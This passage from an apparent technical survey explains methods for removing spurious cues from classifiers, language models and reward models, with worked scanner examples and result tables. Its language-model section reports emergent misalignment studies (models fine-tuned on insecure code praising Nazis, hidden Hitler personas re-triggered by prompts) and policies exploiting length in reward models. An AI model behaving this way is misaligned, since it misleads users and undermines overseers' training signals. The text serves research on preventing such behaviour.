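After the projection, the model treats every scan as untagged. In the scanner example, this gives odds of 4/9 with a lesion and 1/36 without one, so the model ranks the scans correctly but classifies them all as healthy. Dividing by the tag-only odds for an untagged scan, 1/9, restores the correct odds of 4 and 1/4. The hospital could also refit the later layers, but the earlier ones must stay frozen, or the network may learn to represent the tag in a new direction.

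The method assumes that cue and signal lie in roughly perpendicular directions. This assumption may fail in small datasets, and it fails for features the task requires, as Joshi and colleagues found when they erased word overlap. P-ClArC also applies the same projection to every class, even if a feature is a spurious cue for one class and a valid sign of another.

### Subtracting the cue at prediction time

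Counterfactual inference leaves the main model unchanged and corrects its output. It does need a cue-only model, but only when making predictions, so it can be used on a model that a third party hosts. Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, compare what the full model predicts with what the cue alone would predict:

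score(y) = m(y | x) − c × p(y | b)

The method predicts the label with the highest score. It sets c by matching the two models' confidence on validation data, so it needs no shifted data.

This subtracts probabilities, whereas dividing a posterior subtracts log-probabilities. With two equally common labels and c = 1, both give the same decisions. In the scanner example, the lesion determines the decision for any c between 0.48 and 1.18. With three or more labels, subtraction and division can choose different ones.

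The table gives results for BERT, averaged over five runs, with word overlap as the main cue. The MNLI and HANS columns give accuracy in percent. The last two give F1 averaged over the two classes, for duplicate questions from Quora and for PAWS, a shifted test set for the same task.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 65.6 | 94.0 | 31.3 |
| Ordinary, with subtraction | 84.8 | 68.1 | 93.8 | 35.1 |
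| Product of experts | 84.2 | 69.9 | 93.2 | 44.0 |
| Product of experts, with subtraction | 83.9 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 50.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.1 | 66.3 | 92.7 | 32.7 |
| Confidence regularisation, with subtraction | 84.9 | 71.0 | 91.5 | 58.5 |

All the hypotheses in HANS reuse words from the premise, so the cue-only prediction is much the same for every pair of a given type. Subtracting it mostly makes the model more reluctant to predict entailment, so the gain on HANS does not show that the model understands the sentences better. For one type of pair, subtraction after product-of-experts training raised accuracy from 37.0% to 46.7% on examples without entailment and lowered it from 99.1% to 97.3% on examples with entailment.

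Subtraction can also lower in-distribution accuracy. For a model trained with confidence regularisation, it reduced accuracy on ordinary FEVER data from 86.4% to 80.7%. A gentler version first combines the outputs of the two models, then subtracts the result of combining the cue with an uninformative text. It gained less on HANS but hardly changed accuracy on MNLI. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues point out that the causal theory behind this version is exact only for linear models.

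### Separate scores for each group

Another option is to train separate class scores for each value of the cue and combine them, as Zeyu Wang and colleagues proposed for image recognition in 2020. The hospital would train one output layer on tagged scans and another on untagged scans, and both would share the rest of the network. The tag is constant within each group, so it cannot help tell diseased scans from healthy ones.

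For a scan with a lesion, the layer for tagged scans gives odds of 9 × 4 = 36, and the layer for untagged scans gives 1/9 × 4 = 4/9. Averaging their log-odds cancels the 9 and the 1/9 and leaves odds of 4, the same result as dividing out the tag's effect. The hospital doesn't need to know whether the new scan has a tag. If the two factors did not cancel, the hospital could divide each layer's odds by the odds of disease in that layer's training group before averaging.

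The drawback is that each layer learns from lopsided data. The layer for tagged scans has only 50 healthy examples, and the hospital must also apply it to untagged scans, which are unlike any it was trained on.

### Re-estimating the cue where the model is used

All the methods so far discard the cue's contribution. Li, Deng and colleagues argue in *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2026) that this wastes information whenever the signal leaves some doubt about the label. In the scanner example, the lesion-only model is right 80% of the time, while a model that also had information about how a hospital used its tags could reach 90%.

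Their proposal is to keep the cue's term in the posterior formula but estimate it again at the new site, where no labels are available. A classifier that uses only the signal first assigns provisional labels to the new data. Its known error rates then correct the link between cue and label:

p(diseased | b) = (q + h₀ − 1) / (h₀ + h₁ − 1)

Here q is the share of scans with cue value b that the classifier labels diseased, h₁ is the share of diseased scans it labels correctly, and h₀ is the share of healthy scans it labels correctly.

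If a hospital reverses the tags, only 10% of tagged scans are diseased. The lesion classifier, which is correct on 80% of scans in each class (h₀ = h₁ = 0.8), labels 26% of the tagged scans as diseased. The correction gives (0.26 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.10, the true share. Using the tag's new relationship to disease raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. At a hospital with random tags, the corrected share is 50% and the tag has no effect on the prediction.

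The earlier Stable Feature Boosting method introduced this correction but assumed that p(y | g) is the same everywhere, which fails if the disease becomes rarer. Li and colleagues instead rely on p(y | g) / p(y), since a lesion multiplies the odds by 4 however common the disease is. They also train a separate cue predictor for each source of data and weight these predictors by how closely the new example's cue resembles each source. The weights are meant to preserve the cue's information, unlike averaging separate scores to cancel the cue.

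They tested the framework on three collections of pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, each time holding out one style for testing. The table gives average accuracy in percent. GMDG was the strongest of the other methods.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0 | 67.6 | 40.9 |
| Stable Feature Boosting | 81.2 | 69.6 | 43.5 |
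| GMDG | 81.5 | 71.7 | 44.6 |
| Li and colleagues' framework | 83.4 | 72.0 | 44.8 |

The framework came first on all three datasets, but it led GMDG by only 0.3 points on Office-Home and 0.2 points on DomainNet. These datasets also were not built to reverse a cue, so they do not directly test the case where the correction matters most.

The approach needs a reliable signal classifier and a cue that is conditionally independent of the signal given the label. If the lesion classifier were right only 55% of the time, the correction would divide by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in q would become ten percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for separating cue from signal are hard to verify in practice, and recommend testing whether the two are independent. The hospital would also have to repeat the estimate whenever its tagging practice changed.

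### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | Cue labels for the training data | Discarded data or large weights | As a first attempt when the cue is known |
| Group DRO | Cue labels for training and validation data | Careful regularisation and tuning | The worst-served group matters most and has enough examples |
| Last-layer retraining | Cue labels for a small balanced dataset | Very low | A trained network already represents the signal |
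| Just Train Twice | Cue labels for validation data | Two rounds of training | The cue is strong and the labels are clean |
| Group inference | A network that overfits to the cue | Several rounds of training | Nobody has labelled the cue, or there are several cues |
| Splitting the representation | Cue labels for the training data | Minutes to hours of extra training | Others will reuse the representation |
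| Linear erasure | Cue labels for some examples of one class | Low, plus possible refitting of later layers | The model is finished and the cue is separate from the signal |
| Counterfactual inference | A cue-only model and the main model's probabilities | No retraining of the main model, but some in-distribution accuracy | Retraining is impossible |
| Separate scores per group | Cue labels, and every class in every group | One output layer per cue value | The cue has few values and each group is large |
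| Re-estimating the cue | A reliable signal classifier and unlabelled data from the place of use | A new estimate at each site | The signal leaves doubt and using the cue is acceptable |

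## Separating cues in language models and reward models

A language model writes its answers, unlike a classifier, and fine-tuning on example answers can teach it anything those answers have in common. The spurious cue may therefore be a trait of the answers, such as a persona, a political slant or a tendency to be long. In multiple-choice questions, it may be the position of an option.

Such a trait can spread to prompts unrelated to the training task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

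Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues explain it as shortcut learning in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The insecure code came from a model instructed to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would, so every example contains both the coding task and the persona. They write the fine-tuned model's answers as a sum over personas:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, persona) × p(persona | prompt)

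A pretrained model fits the persona to the prompt. Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, including those unrelated to code.

As evidence, they cite an earlier experiment in which users asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, and no broad misalignment appeared. Dubiński and colleagues have since weakened this evidence. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned teaching materials. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

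### GRASP step by step

GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, searches the weights for the unwanted trait, so nobody has to name the trait in advance. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a compact change ΔW to it.

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and save the final ΔW for each matrix.
2. Split each ΔW into simple parts, ordered by size, with a singular value decomposition. Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input and writes one direction u into its output. The largest part, uvᵀ, is the suspected cue.
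3. Discard the first fine-tune and start again from the pretrained model. At every step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ, which removes the part of the update that would strengthen the suspected cue.

The largest part is the cue only under three assumptions:

- The cue is coherent. It pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
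- The task is complex. Its average push is spread about evenly over many directions, as with insecure code, which includes database injection, buffer overflows and passwords written into programs.
- The cue is surprising. The pretrained model does not expect it to accompany the task, so its push is much stronger than the task's.

Under these assumptions, the match between uvᵀ and the true cue, which is 1 if they coincide, is at least

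1 − 2T / (S√r) − noise,

where T is the size of the task's average push, S the size of the cue's, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the cue's push is five times the task's and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 apart from noise. Removing one direction then costs at most a quarter of the task's average push.

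The scanner example is too simple for this. Its first training step changes the tag and lesion weights in the ratio 400 to 300. Because the classifier has a single output, that update has only one direction, which mixes tag and lesion, and removing it would leave nothing to learn from in that step.

GRASP removes new reliance on the trait but leaves the underlying concept in place. The projection keeps uᵀWv near its pretrained value, so the model keeps what it had already learned along that direction. This can be useful because a coding model, for example, may need information about how attackers think to recognise a vulnerability. The constraint holds only approximately because the optimiser rescales the gradients, but in one model the projection still reduced the update's alignment with the removed direction by a factor of 49 on average.

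### Results and comparison with concept ablation

The main alternative is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025. It finds the directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. This is linear erasure applied during training, and it requires someone to identify the concept first.

The table gives Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. "Misaligned" is the percentage of answers to general questions that are misaligned, first excluding incoherent answers, then including them. "Task" is the percentage of coding answers that contain a vulnerability, which should be high because the fine-tuning was meant to teach this. "Labelled projection" changes the gradient as GRASP does but finds the direction from labelled answers.

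| Training | Misaligned, coherent only | Misaligned, all answers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled projection, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled projection, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

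With the labelled direction, misalignment returned in the second epoch, apparently because the model learned other directions for the persona. Misalignment stayed at zero with GRASP, while the task score rose.

The second test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers on other topics from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from roughly 20 to four out of about 800 answers per model. The model's adherence to the medical training style stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Ablating the same direction during training reduced the misalignment rate only to 1.3%, though adherence rose to 2.85. Ablating it at prediction time reduced the rate to 0.3%, but adherence fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 questions.

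The third test used financial advice from Reddit, where 70% of the training documents leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. On unrelated political topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's right-leaning score from 0.336 to 0.473 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 0.397, less than half the increase. The financial substance of the answers scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below the pretrained model's 1.69.

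### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead of a computed direction. Each training prompt asks for the unwanted trait, and test prompts omit this request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered test prompts in English, often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code.

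Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to learn it. In an idealised version of the scanner example, a language model reads descriptions of the scans, and an instruction that tagged scans are usually diseased makes it multiply the odds of disease by 9 when it sees a tag. The correct odds for a scan with a tag and a lesion are 36, so the weights have to supply only the factor of 4 for the lesion. The instruction plays the same role as the bias-only model in a product of experts. If the instruction raises the odds only by a factor of 3, the weights will learn the remaining factor of 3 for the tag.

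Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method directly on a spurious cue. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this correlation. Each prompt listed the review's topics, which made the cue easier to learn.

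The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Even the worst of the six did substantially better than training normally and adding a corrective instruction at test time. Instructions about an irrelevant topic, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so a mere difference between training and test prompts does not explain the gain. The more strongly an instruction made the untrained model use the cue, the better it worked in training (correlation 0.90), which agrees with the calculation above.

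The instruction's wording can matter in ways that are hard to predict. In another test by Wichers and colleagues, the unwanted trait was agreeing with users' wrong answers. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. The method also requires knowing the unwanted trait in advance.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reused the ambiance test to see whether training a model to agree with itself would remove its reliance on the cue. With five methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers, reliance fell in half of 173 runs, as expected by chance. Such training corrects disagreements between a model's answers, so it has nothing to correct when the model uses ambiance consistently.

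### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model may still learn the trait and express it only under certain prompts. When Wichers and colleagues told their inoculated model to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, it relied on that cue more than a model trained without inoculation.

Dubiński and colleagues found that much less similar prompts can also bring a trait back. They trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, some with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so when tested without the prompt, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and raised the rate to 90% in others. Even an instruction never to adopt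 unexpected characters could trigger the persona. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the size of the problem depends on the wording.

Training a model on its own answers helped in some cases. In a test with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under the original instruction after training on its own answers, compared with 22% after training on another model's. Benign and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers.

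*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to predict which prompts will bring the behaviour back. The behaviour returned most strongly when a prompt put the model into an internal state close to that of the inoculated training examples. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model family and two behaviours.

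Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a set of weights. They train a LoRA adapter on other data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze this adapter, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and remove it before the model is used. This is even closer to product-of-experts training, because the frozen adapter is a separate trained component that already supplies the trait.

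An adapter can also work for traits that no instruction elicits. One dataset contained French text in a cipher, and the goal was for the model to learn French but not the cipher. The model could not use the cipher on request, so inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning it. All three versions of the adapter method taught the model French without reliably teaching it the cipher.

Across nine such tasks, the adapter methods gave the best observed trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Inoculation prompting did worse, and CAFT did worse still on average. Riché and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals are wide. The simplest adapter left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it kept less of the wanted trait. The adapter version that kept the most of the wanted trait left more triggers.

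### Cutting off the tail of the update

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) also decompose the fine-tuning update, ΔW, but reach almost the opposite conclusion to GRASP. They keep the largest parts of ΔW and delete the smallest, without retraining. They link the method to shortcut learning and suggest that fine-tuning stores broad task patterns in the largest parts and weaker, less consistent cues in the smallest.

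The experiments measured the gap in accuracy between aligned and conflicting examples for three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets: CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and the Quora question pairs. With only 5% to 20% of the parts kept, the gap shrank by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract gives a reduction of up to fivefold, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

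Keeping the smallest parts or a random selection worked less well, so it matters which parts are kept. But some of the improvement may come simply from moving the model back towards its pretrained state. In another test, where a marker in film reviews predicted the label perfectly, deleting nearly all of the update raised accuracy on balanced data from about 51% to 87%, because the pretrained model could already judge the reviews. Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free, but they chose how much of the update to keep by measuring the gap, which requires labels for the cue.

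The conflict with GRASP may come from the data. Every insecure-code example had the same surprising persona, whereas word overlap and mentions of minority groups only sometimes accompany the label. The fine-tuning also differed. GRASP uses LoRA, while Sun and Troitskii changed all the weights and found that LoRA training gave no comparable reduction. Someone using either method therefore has to check whether the cue is in the largest part or the tail, because deleting the largest part could remove the task, and deleting the tail could leave a strong persona untouched.

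### Dividing out answer positions

In a multiple-choice test, a language model may favour option A whatever it contains. Chujie Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe in 2023. It treats the probability of choosing a position as a product:

p(position i) ∝ preference for position i × p(answer shown in position i)

To estimate the model's preference for each position, the method asks it a few questions several times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position. Averaging the log-probabilities for each position cancels the effect of the answers and leaves the preference. The method then divides the predictions for all other questions by this preference. The model needs to answer those questions only once.

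Suppose a model favours position A over position B by odds of 3 and the right answer over the wrong one by odds of 2. The odds of choosing A are 3 × 2 = 6 when the right answer is in position A and 3/2 when it is in position B, so the model wrongly chooses A in the second case. The geometric mean of 6 and 3/2 is 3, which is the position preference. Dividing both odds by 3 gives 2 and 1/2, so the model now chooses the right answer in both cases.

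This is the same division as in the scanner example, with position in place of the tag. It needs no retraining, but it assumes that the position preference is the same for every question and does not depend on the options' content.

### Steering clinical predictions

A fixed correction of this kind fails when the cue affects each input differently. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one word that gave the patient's gender, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, changed the answer in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. Adding the same constant to the score for "Yes" or "No" in every case introduced more errors than it fixed, at every strength they tried.

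Their method decides case by case. At each layer, it converts the model's internal state into provisional scores for "Yes" and "No" and takes the difference, called the margin. It then compares the margin at an early layer with the one at the last layer:

- If the two layers favour different answers, it leaves the prediction alone.
- If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a set threshold, it pushes the final answer towards the early preference.
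- If they agree but the margin has not grown enough, it pushes against an early "Yes" and leaves an early "No" alone.

The method fixed 17.7% of errors and broke 1.3% of correct predictions. Asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% of errors but broke 47.5% of correct predictions. Two activation-steering methods, which need matched examples that differ only in the cue, fixed only slightly more answers than they broke.

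Sakib and colleagues' method reduced the share of predictions that changed with an irrelevant gender word from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but the share rose for two diseases. They relate the problem to shortcut learning, although their method does not identify a cue. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and 4.9% of the others, which suggests that it mostly acts on errors caused by the cue.

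### Length and style in reward models

In most reward models, the difference between two responses' scores r gives the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other:

log [ p(A preferred) / p(B preferred) ] = r(A) − r(B)

Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write responses with high scores. If the reward model has learned the length cue, the policy can raise its score by writing more. The policy can produce the cue itself, whereas a classifier is affected by a cue only when an input happens to contain it. *DynaCF* (2026) lists formatting, expressions of confidence and template phrases as other such cues, and warns that policy training can amplify them.

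Shen and colleagues' product of experts adds a main score and a length score. Both are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. If a longer response gets odds of 3 for its length and 2 for its quality, the two scores together account for the observed odds of 6, and the main score keeps only the factor of 2 for quality. This does not always help in practice, as the tests on mathematical solutions showed.

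Recent methods use causal ideas to cover more cues. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the training loss that encourages counterfactual invariance to irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into factors that determine the reward and factors that should not affect it, such as length or style.

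*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on neurons tied to particular cues while a trained reward model scores a response, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy improved on pairs where length, word overlap or exclamation marks favoured the worse response, and overall performance held steady. Two older corrections for length often improved accuracy on such pairs but reduced it on pairs where the longer response was better.

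Wang and colleagues found an extreme case of this trade-off when they compared their weighting of response pairs with a version that used length alone. The table gives accuracy in percent from a single run. The last column is the average on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Training | Style favours the right response | Neutral style | Style favours the wrong response | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
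| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Weights from measured effects | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Weights from length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

Weighting by length alone gave by far the best result on the hard pairs, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell below the 50% expected from guessing because the reward model had learned to use length in the opposite direction.

### Whether the trained policy improves

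Higher accuracy on pairs does not guarantee a better policy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems and subtracted an estimated effect of length from the reward. The uncorrected reward favoured short answers, and the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. As the correction increased, the change in length was −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%, so under the full correction the policy exploited length by writing longer answers instead. These runs left out a threshold that the full method applies to the corrected score. In one run, the trained policy solved 16.2% of competition problems at the first attempt, down from 21.2% before training.

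There is some evidence that responses improve. In the work on neurons tied to particular cues, intervening on the neurons for paragraph formatting improved the benchmark scores of the resulting responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a clearer gain from a method that is not specifically causal. It compared a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from people's written feedback with one whose reward model had learned only from which response people preferred. On average across four language-model judges, the first policy won 52.3% of comparisons and the second 39.4%. The first also wrote shorter answers, so the result can't be due to judges preferring longer ones. The margin ranged from 23 points with one judge to less than six with two others.

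## Testing whether the model still uses the cue

A single score can't show that a model has stopped using a spurious cue. The table gives the results of three classifiers in the scanner example. One uses the tag, one uses the lesion, and one has learned to use the tag in reverse, so it labels tagged scans as healthy.

| Test | Follows the tag | Follows the lesion | Reverses the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
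| Accuracy, tags as in training | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy, tags randomised | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy, tags reversed | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Decisions that change with the tag | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Agreement with the tag-only model, tags randomised | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Someone who looked only at in-distribution accuracy would choose the first classifier, and someone who looked only at reversed tags would choose the third.

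### Accuracy with the cue randomised or reversed

The hospital can erase every tag from its test scans and paste tags back onto a random half. If editing is impractical, it can apply inverse-probability weights to the existing test scans, but then anything else unusual about the few conflicting patients also affects the result.

The drop in accuracy from the in-distribution test to the randomised one measures how much the model gains from the cue. The hospital also needs the reversed test, because a model gets 50% accuracy on randomised tags whether it follows the tag or reverses it. The hospital should look for similar accuracy in all three tests.

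HANS has the same weakness if researchers report only the pairs without entailment. A model that never predicted entailment would score 100% on them.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy reveals both faulty classifiers, but it often depends on very few examples. Delzer and Bender used training and validation sets in which the cue matched the label in 98% of the images. Each group in which the cue and label conflicted had only two validation images, so a model's accuracy there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On tissue slides from two hospitals, an ordinary network reached 99.0% overall validation accuracy but 9.2% on the worst group of a balanced test set.

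If the scanner hospital sets aside a fifth of its 1,000 scans, each conflicting group will have ten scans. If the true accuracy on a group is 80%, the standard error of its estimate is 13 percentage points with ten scans and 4 with 100. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be below the true lowest accuracy, so the hospital should report the size and accuracy of every group.

### Paired inputs

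The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to compare its predictions on pairs of inputs that differ only in that cue. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs for which the model's decision changes, but it can miss a cue that shifts the predicted probabilities without changing the decision.

Suppose a model starts from even odds of disease. A tag multiplies those odds by 3 and its absence divides them by 3, while a lesion multiplies them by 4 and its absence divides them by 4. The model gives a scan with a lesion a 92% chance of disease with a tag and 57% without one. Its decision depends only on whether there is a lesion, so the flip rate is zero, but adding the tag still raises the log-odds by 2.2.

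The choice of test matters most when several cues carry the same information. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues. Changing one cue rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on flipped predictions found no cue in three of five runs, while a test based on the change in the model's score found all eight.

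Any edit can shift the score a little, so the test needs control edits. Alavi first used irrelevant changes such as cropping as the control, but 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping a background for another of the same type, were then wrongly identified as real cues. With placebo edits as the control, none were. For its control, the hospital could erase a tag and paste an identical one back.

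The edits also need checking, because a low flip rate is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the cue if the cue is still in the picture. When Alavi used a generative model to edit bird photographs and other images, the model damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

Alavi also derives a limit on the model's error on edited inputs:

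error after editing ≤ error before editing + flip rate / (1 − share of faulty edits)

The full version adds allowances for sampling error and takes the largest value over all types of edit. It also assumes that the check on edits does not favour some inputs over others. For a model that is wrong on 20% of scans and changes 4% of its decisions when the tag is edited, with at most 5% of the edits faulty, the limit is 24.2%. On bird photographs the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit does not cover cues that nobody edits or groups in which every cue is reversed.

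Delzer and Bender describe a search that does not require anyone to name the cue first. An algorithm looks for a small, realistic change to an image that flips the model's decision, and a person judges whether the new image really belongs to the other class. In one example, the decision changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark had become more opaque, while the mouth stayed the same. Feedback accuracy is the share of changes that the person accepts as real changes of class. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data took the person's place.

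### Agreement with the bias-only model

When nobody can edit the cue cleanly, as is often the case in text, the main model's agreement with the bias-only model gives indirect evidence. Some agreement is normal because both models are often right. With two labels, if the models' errors are unrelated and equally common for both labels, we would expect

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

where a and b are the two models' accuracies. A lesion-only classifier and a tag-only classifier should agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the first hospital's scans. A higher figure would mean that the main model's errors tend to follow the tag, and a lower one would suggest that it reverses the tag. If the bias-only model has learned part of the signal, high agreement may be harmless.

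### What probes found after debiasing

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) uses probes to check the common assumption that a model with less biased predictions has also learned less biased features.

They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, both in the ordinary way and with several debiasing methods. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe on the vector that BERT passes to its output layer. For NLI, the probes had to detect three properties:

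- every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise ("overlap")
- the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- the hypothesis contains a word from a list of 27 negations

Half the examples in each probing task had the property. Mendelson and Belinkov measured the probe's accuracy and also its compression:

compression = bits needed to transmit the answers without the representation / bits needed with it

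Without the representation, each yes-or-no answer takes one bit to encode. A compression of 3.2 means that the representation reduces this to 0.31 bits, and a compression of 4.0 means 0.25 bits. The probe trains on growing portions of the data and encodes the next portion each time, so a cue that takes many examples to detect gets a lower compression.

The table gives their results for overlap on MNLI as means and standard deviations over five runs. The last column is percent accuracy on HANS pairs whose words overlap without entailment. The first two debiased models used overlap features as the cue, and the last used TinyBERT as the bias-only model.

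| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 ± 0.0 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 ± 18.8 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 91.7 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| Focal loss | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 92.6 | 67.4 ± 9.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 92.3 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |
| Focal loss with TinyBERT | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 93.6 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |

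Every debiasing method improved accuracy on HANS and made overlap easier to extract from the model's representation. For most methods, though, ordinary fine-tuning had already caused most of the increase in extractability. Raising the exponent of the focal loss from 1 to 4 also made overlap easier to extract. Nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and length, changed little between ordinary and debiased models, so debiasing had not simply made the representation richer overall.

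The pattern was weaker in other experiments. On FEVER, the compression for negation rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of the focal loss made overlap harder to read than ordinary training did, but improved accuracy on HANS. Some models trained on MNLI did no better on hard examples even though negation had become easier to read.

Across models, compression and robustness were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. Each comparison covered only six to eight models, and none of the correlations would be statistically significant on its own.

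### Whether a readable cue is a failure

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that debiasing predictions is a poor way to obtain unbiased representations, but they add that a more readable cue is "not necessarily a bad trait". There is a good argument that a model needs the word-overlap cue. To decide whether "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the actor paid the doctor", it has to detect that the words are the same and then compare their order. Debiasing gives more weight to pairs of this kind, so it may train the model to detect overlap. Joshi and colleagues' finding that erasing overlap harms accuracy supports the argument that the model needs it.

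The argument does not apply to the scanner tag, since a model can find a lesion without determining whether the image has a tag. It may apply to a scanner that brightens every image, because the model may have to correct for the added brightness.

A less favourable explanation is that the model may have learned to treat overlap as evidence against entailment. Such a model would also need to detect overlap, and it would do well on the HANS pairs in the table because none of them is an entailment pair. Accuracy on entailment pairs would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could also change the overlap information in the representation and see which way the predictions move.

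A probe can't show whether the model uses a cue. A low probe score also doesn't prove that the cue is absent, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

### Variation between runs

Clark and colleagues trained BERT eight times with each of their methods and published the spread of accuracies on HANS.

| Training | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
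|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.35 | 57.97 | 65.98 |
| Reweighting | 3.54 | 62.53 | 74.52 |
| Product of experts | 3.71 | 60.63 | 71.51 |
| Learned-mixin | 3.03 | 57.49 | 68.01 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 2.57 | 60.59 | 68.55 |

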